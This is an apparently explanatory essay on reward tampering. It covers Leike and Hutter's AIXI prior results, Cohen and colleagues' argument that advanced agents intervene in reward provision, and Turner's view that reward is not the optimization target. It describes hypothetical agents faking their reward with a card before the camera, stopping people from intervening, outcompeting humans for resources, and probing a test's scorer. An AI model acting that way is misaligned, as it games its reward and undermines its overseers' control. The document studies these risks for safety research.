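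Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" for an agent that counts reward only from its first $m$ steps. Programs on the universal machine that defines this prior begin with $m$ extra bits that scramble the agent's actions. If the only two actions are sweeping and idling, then for every program that rewards sweeping but not idling, an equally long program does the reverse. The agent therefore expects the same reward whatever it does, and whether it uses the delusion box depends on its tie-breaking rule.

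Leike and Hutter call the machines behind these priors unnatural, but nobody has found a definition of a natural machine that would exclude them. One could require that programs for the chosen machine translate into short programs for some reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference machine.

Leike and Hutter's results also undermine the usual reasons for treating AIXI as an ideal. Hibbard cited Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that *every* policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments, because for any policy, some environment gives it high reward and its rivals low reward. Legg's measure of intelligence also depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, and under some choices an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

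The prior matters less in some settings. In a finite world where no mistake is permanent, an agent whose effective horizon keeps growing learns to act optimally. Extra exploration also helps. Lattimore's BayesExp approaches the best possible average reward for any choice of universal machine, but it has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are likely to be very harmful or dangerous. The exploration that helps an agent overcome a bad prior could also lead it to try the delusion box, or to accept a Simpleton Gambit it can't reverse.

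For an agent stored in its environment, the prior may leave out the true world altogether, as Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI showed.

### Does reward mean the task or the number?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, give the strongest later defence of the claim that a capable agent will tamper with its reward. They argue that the agent would have a reason to find out whether tampering works, whereas Ring and Orseau assumed that it already believed in the delusion box.

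Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box perfectly measures how good the world is and shows the result on a screen as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The designers want the agent to improve the world.

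The agent's experience fits two hypotheses:

- Its reward is the number on the screen.
- Its reward is the number the camera sees.

Both hypotheses make the same predictions until something comes between the camera and the screen. The agent can test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward becomes 1 while the screen shows 0.6, the camera hypothesis is right.

Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that an agent may confuse a message with what it refers to. Designers send a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, but the agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them. No observation can refute this conclusion, because every observation about the goal arrives as a message.

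Penalties are just as ambiguous. *Reward Function Design* points out that a penalty for lying and stealing looks to the learner like a penalty for getting caught. The second reading may even fit the data better, because thefts that nobody notices go unpunished.

Cohen and colleagues base their conclusion on six assumptions. The right-hand column lists cases in which each might fail.

| Assumption | Where it might fail |
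|---|---|
| 1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as people do | Systems built for narrow tasks |
| 2. It is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning and to act rationally on them | Agents that imitate people, quantilize, or avoid plans that might turn out badly |
| 3. It is unlikely to have a large bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical signal | An agent that has only ever seen chessboards |
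| 4. Testing that hypothesis costs little, whichever hypothesis is true | Agents with a short horizon |
| 5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, it is probably possible for an agent with enough actions to choose from | An agent in a sealed room |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible | Agents no more capable than the people who oversee them |

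Assumptions 2 and 4 give the agent a reason to hold up the card, just as a far-sighted agent had a reason to try the delusion box once. If the agent counts $N$ steps, honest work pays 0.6 per step and the test costs one step's reward, the test is worth making when the agent's credence in the camera hypothesis exceeds

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4N + 0.6}$$

For 100 steps this is the same 1.5 percent as for the delusion box, and for 1,000 steps it is about 0.15 percent.

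Assumption 3 concerns the prior, and whether a bias in the prior counts as "large" depends on the horizon. If the camera hypothesis takes 5 bits more to describe than the screen hypothesis, an agent with AIXI's prior gives it a credence of about 3 percent and makes the test even with $N = 100$. If it takes 8 bits more, the credence is about 0.4 percent, and the agent makes the test with $N = 1000$ but not with $N = 100$.

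The bias could be very large for a program that has only played chess, because "the world is a chessboard" is a much shorter description than "the world is a planet, on which a computer simulates a chessboard". An agent that works in the physical world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so it needs few extra bits to describe its own reward signal. But Leike and Hutter's results show that a universal prior doesn't guarantee this. An agent with a dogmatic prior might consider the camera hypothesis quite likely and still refuse to hold up the card.

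Assumptions 5 and 6 extend the argument from tampering to conflict with people. People would take the card away, so the agent has a reason to stop them. According to the University of Oxford, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. In the delusion box, by contrast, the agent ignored the world once it had a perfect reward. The conclusion about conflict requires an agent that looks far ahead and believes it can still make its reward more secure.

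The paper discusses myopia, imitation learning, quantilization, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning as ways to avoid the problem, and raises concerns about each. Most of these approaches work by giving up something that makes an agent useful. For example, a myopic agent won't tamper with its reward if doing so would take longer than its planning horizon, but for the same reason it won't start other long projects.

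### Does a trained system seek reward at all?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner rejects the premise that a trained agent maximizes the reward it will observe. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network with rewards, won't produce agents that primarily value their reward signal for its own sake. In his view, reward changes the network by "chiseling" patterns of thought into it, rather than expressing how good an outcome is, as a utility function does.

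A simple training rule shows the difference from AIXI:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $\alpha$ is the size of the training step. After the network takes action $a$ in state $s$ and receives reward $r$, the rule makes that action more likely in that state, by an amount proportional to $r$. AIXI's formula uses predicted rewards to choose an action, whereas in this rule the reward appears only after the action, and the policy $\pi_\theta$ doesn't need to predict it.

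In Turner's example, rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens its routines for recognizing rubbish, looking for it and putting it away. The robot may end up seeking rubbish without representing reward.

Such a robot might never learn to tamper. If it tampers with a probability of one in a million at each step and trains for 10,000 steps, it has about a 1 percent chance of ever tampering. If it never tampers, training has no tampering to reinforce. A robot that understood tampering might still refuse it, as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because the faked rewards would train it to stop caring about rubbish. But if the robot does tamper during training, the learning rule strengthens tampering like any other rewarded action.

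Turner's argument challenges the application of the formal results to trained networks. It is consistent with the results themselves, which concern agents defined as reward maximizers. It doesn't cover systems that use a model of the world to search for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Those systems are reward maximizers by design, even if their world model was learned.

A second reply concerns networks without an explicit search for reward. Suppose an agent has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each, and its reward is the score. To do well across many games, its policy must form hypotheses about what raises the score and act on them. If training produces such a policy, the agent seeks reward in these games, even if nobody wrote that goal into its code.

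An agent that acts to maximize its reward has the same reason to tamper with the score whatever its deeper motive, even if it pursues the score for some other reason, as a person might play for points out of competitiveness. It matters more whether the agent will also seek reward in other tasks. A network might treat the score as the goal in a game and a clean floor as the goal in a kitchen. The video game argument shows that reward-seeking is useful in some settings, but not that training will make agents seek reward in general.

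The evidence from human behaviour is also disputed. The brain learns partly from rewards, yet most people don't spend their lives trying to stimulate their reward centres, which suggests that learning from reward needn't produce a reward maximizer. But people also have innate drives, such as sexual attraction, so their behaviour is weak evidence about a network that gets all its goals from reward.

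In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes an agent that falls between a reward maximizer and Turner's trained routines. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the agent both learns from reward and aims for it. In the "evidentialist" alternative, a hidden parameter determines what is valuable, and reward signals are evidence about that parameter. New information can then change what the agent wants without any reward, as when someone who wants a donut reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less.

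This resembles Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning, and an agent of this kind would not automatically aim for a larger number. But it would still have to infer the hidden parameter, and there it would face the ambiguity Cohen and colleagues describe, in which the same rewards could be evidence either that clean floors are valuable or that high readings are.

### Telling reward-seeking from habit

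Even if a trained system interfered with its own scoring, that would not settle this dispute. Suppose some AI agents stop partway through a test to find out how the scorer works, but do not try to steal the answers.

An agent that plans to maximize reward and doesn't know what produces it would behave like this, as Cohen and colleagues' argument predicts. So would a network whose training had strengthened the habit of studying how a test works, which fits Turner's account. A knowledge-seeking agent might also investigate the scorer because it didn't yet understand how the scorer worked. The behaviour would therefore be evidence that the systems were interested in the scorer, but not that they valued a high score for its own sake.

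Unlike training, a test need not change the network, so a test score may not be a reward in the sense of the training rule above.

A more informative experiment would convincingly tell the agents that nobody will score their work. Agents that plan for the score should then stop attending to the scorer, while agents that attend to it out of habit from training might continue.
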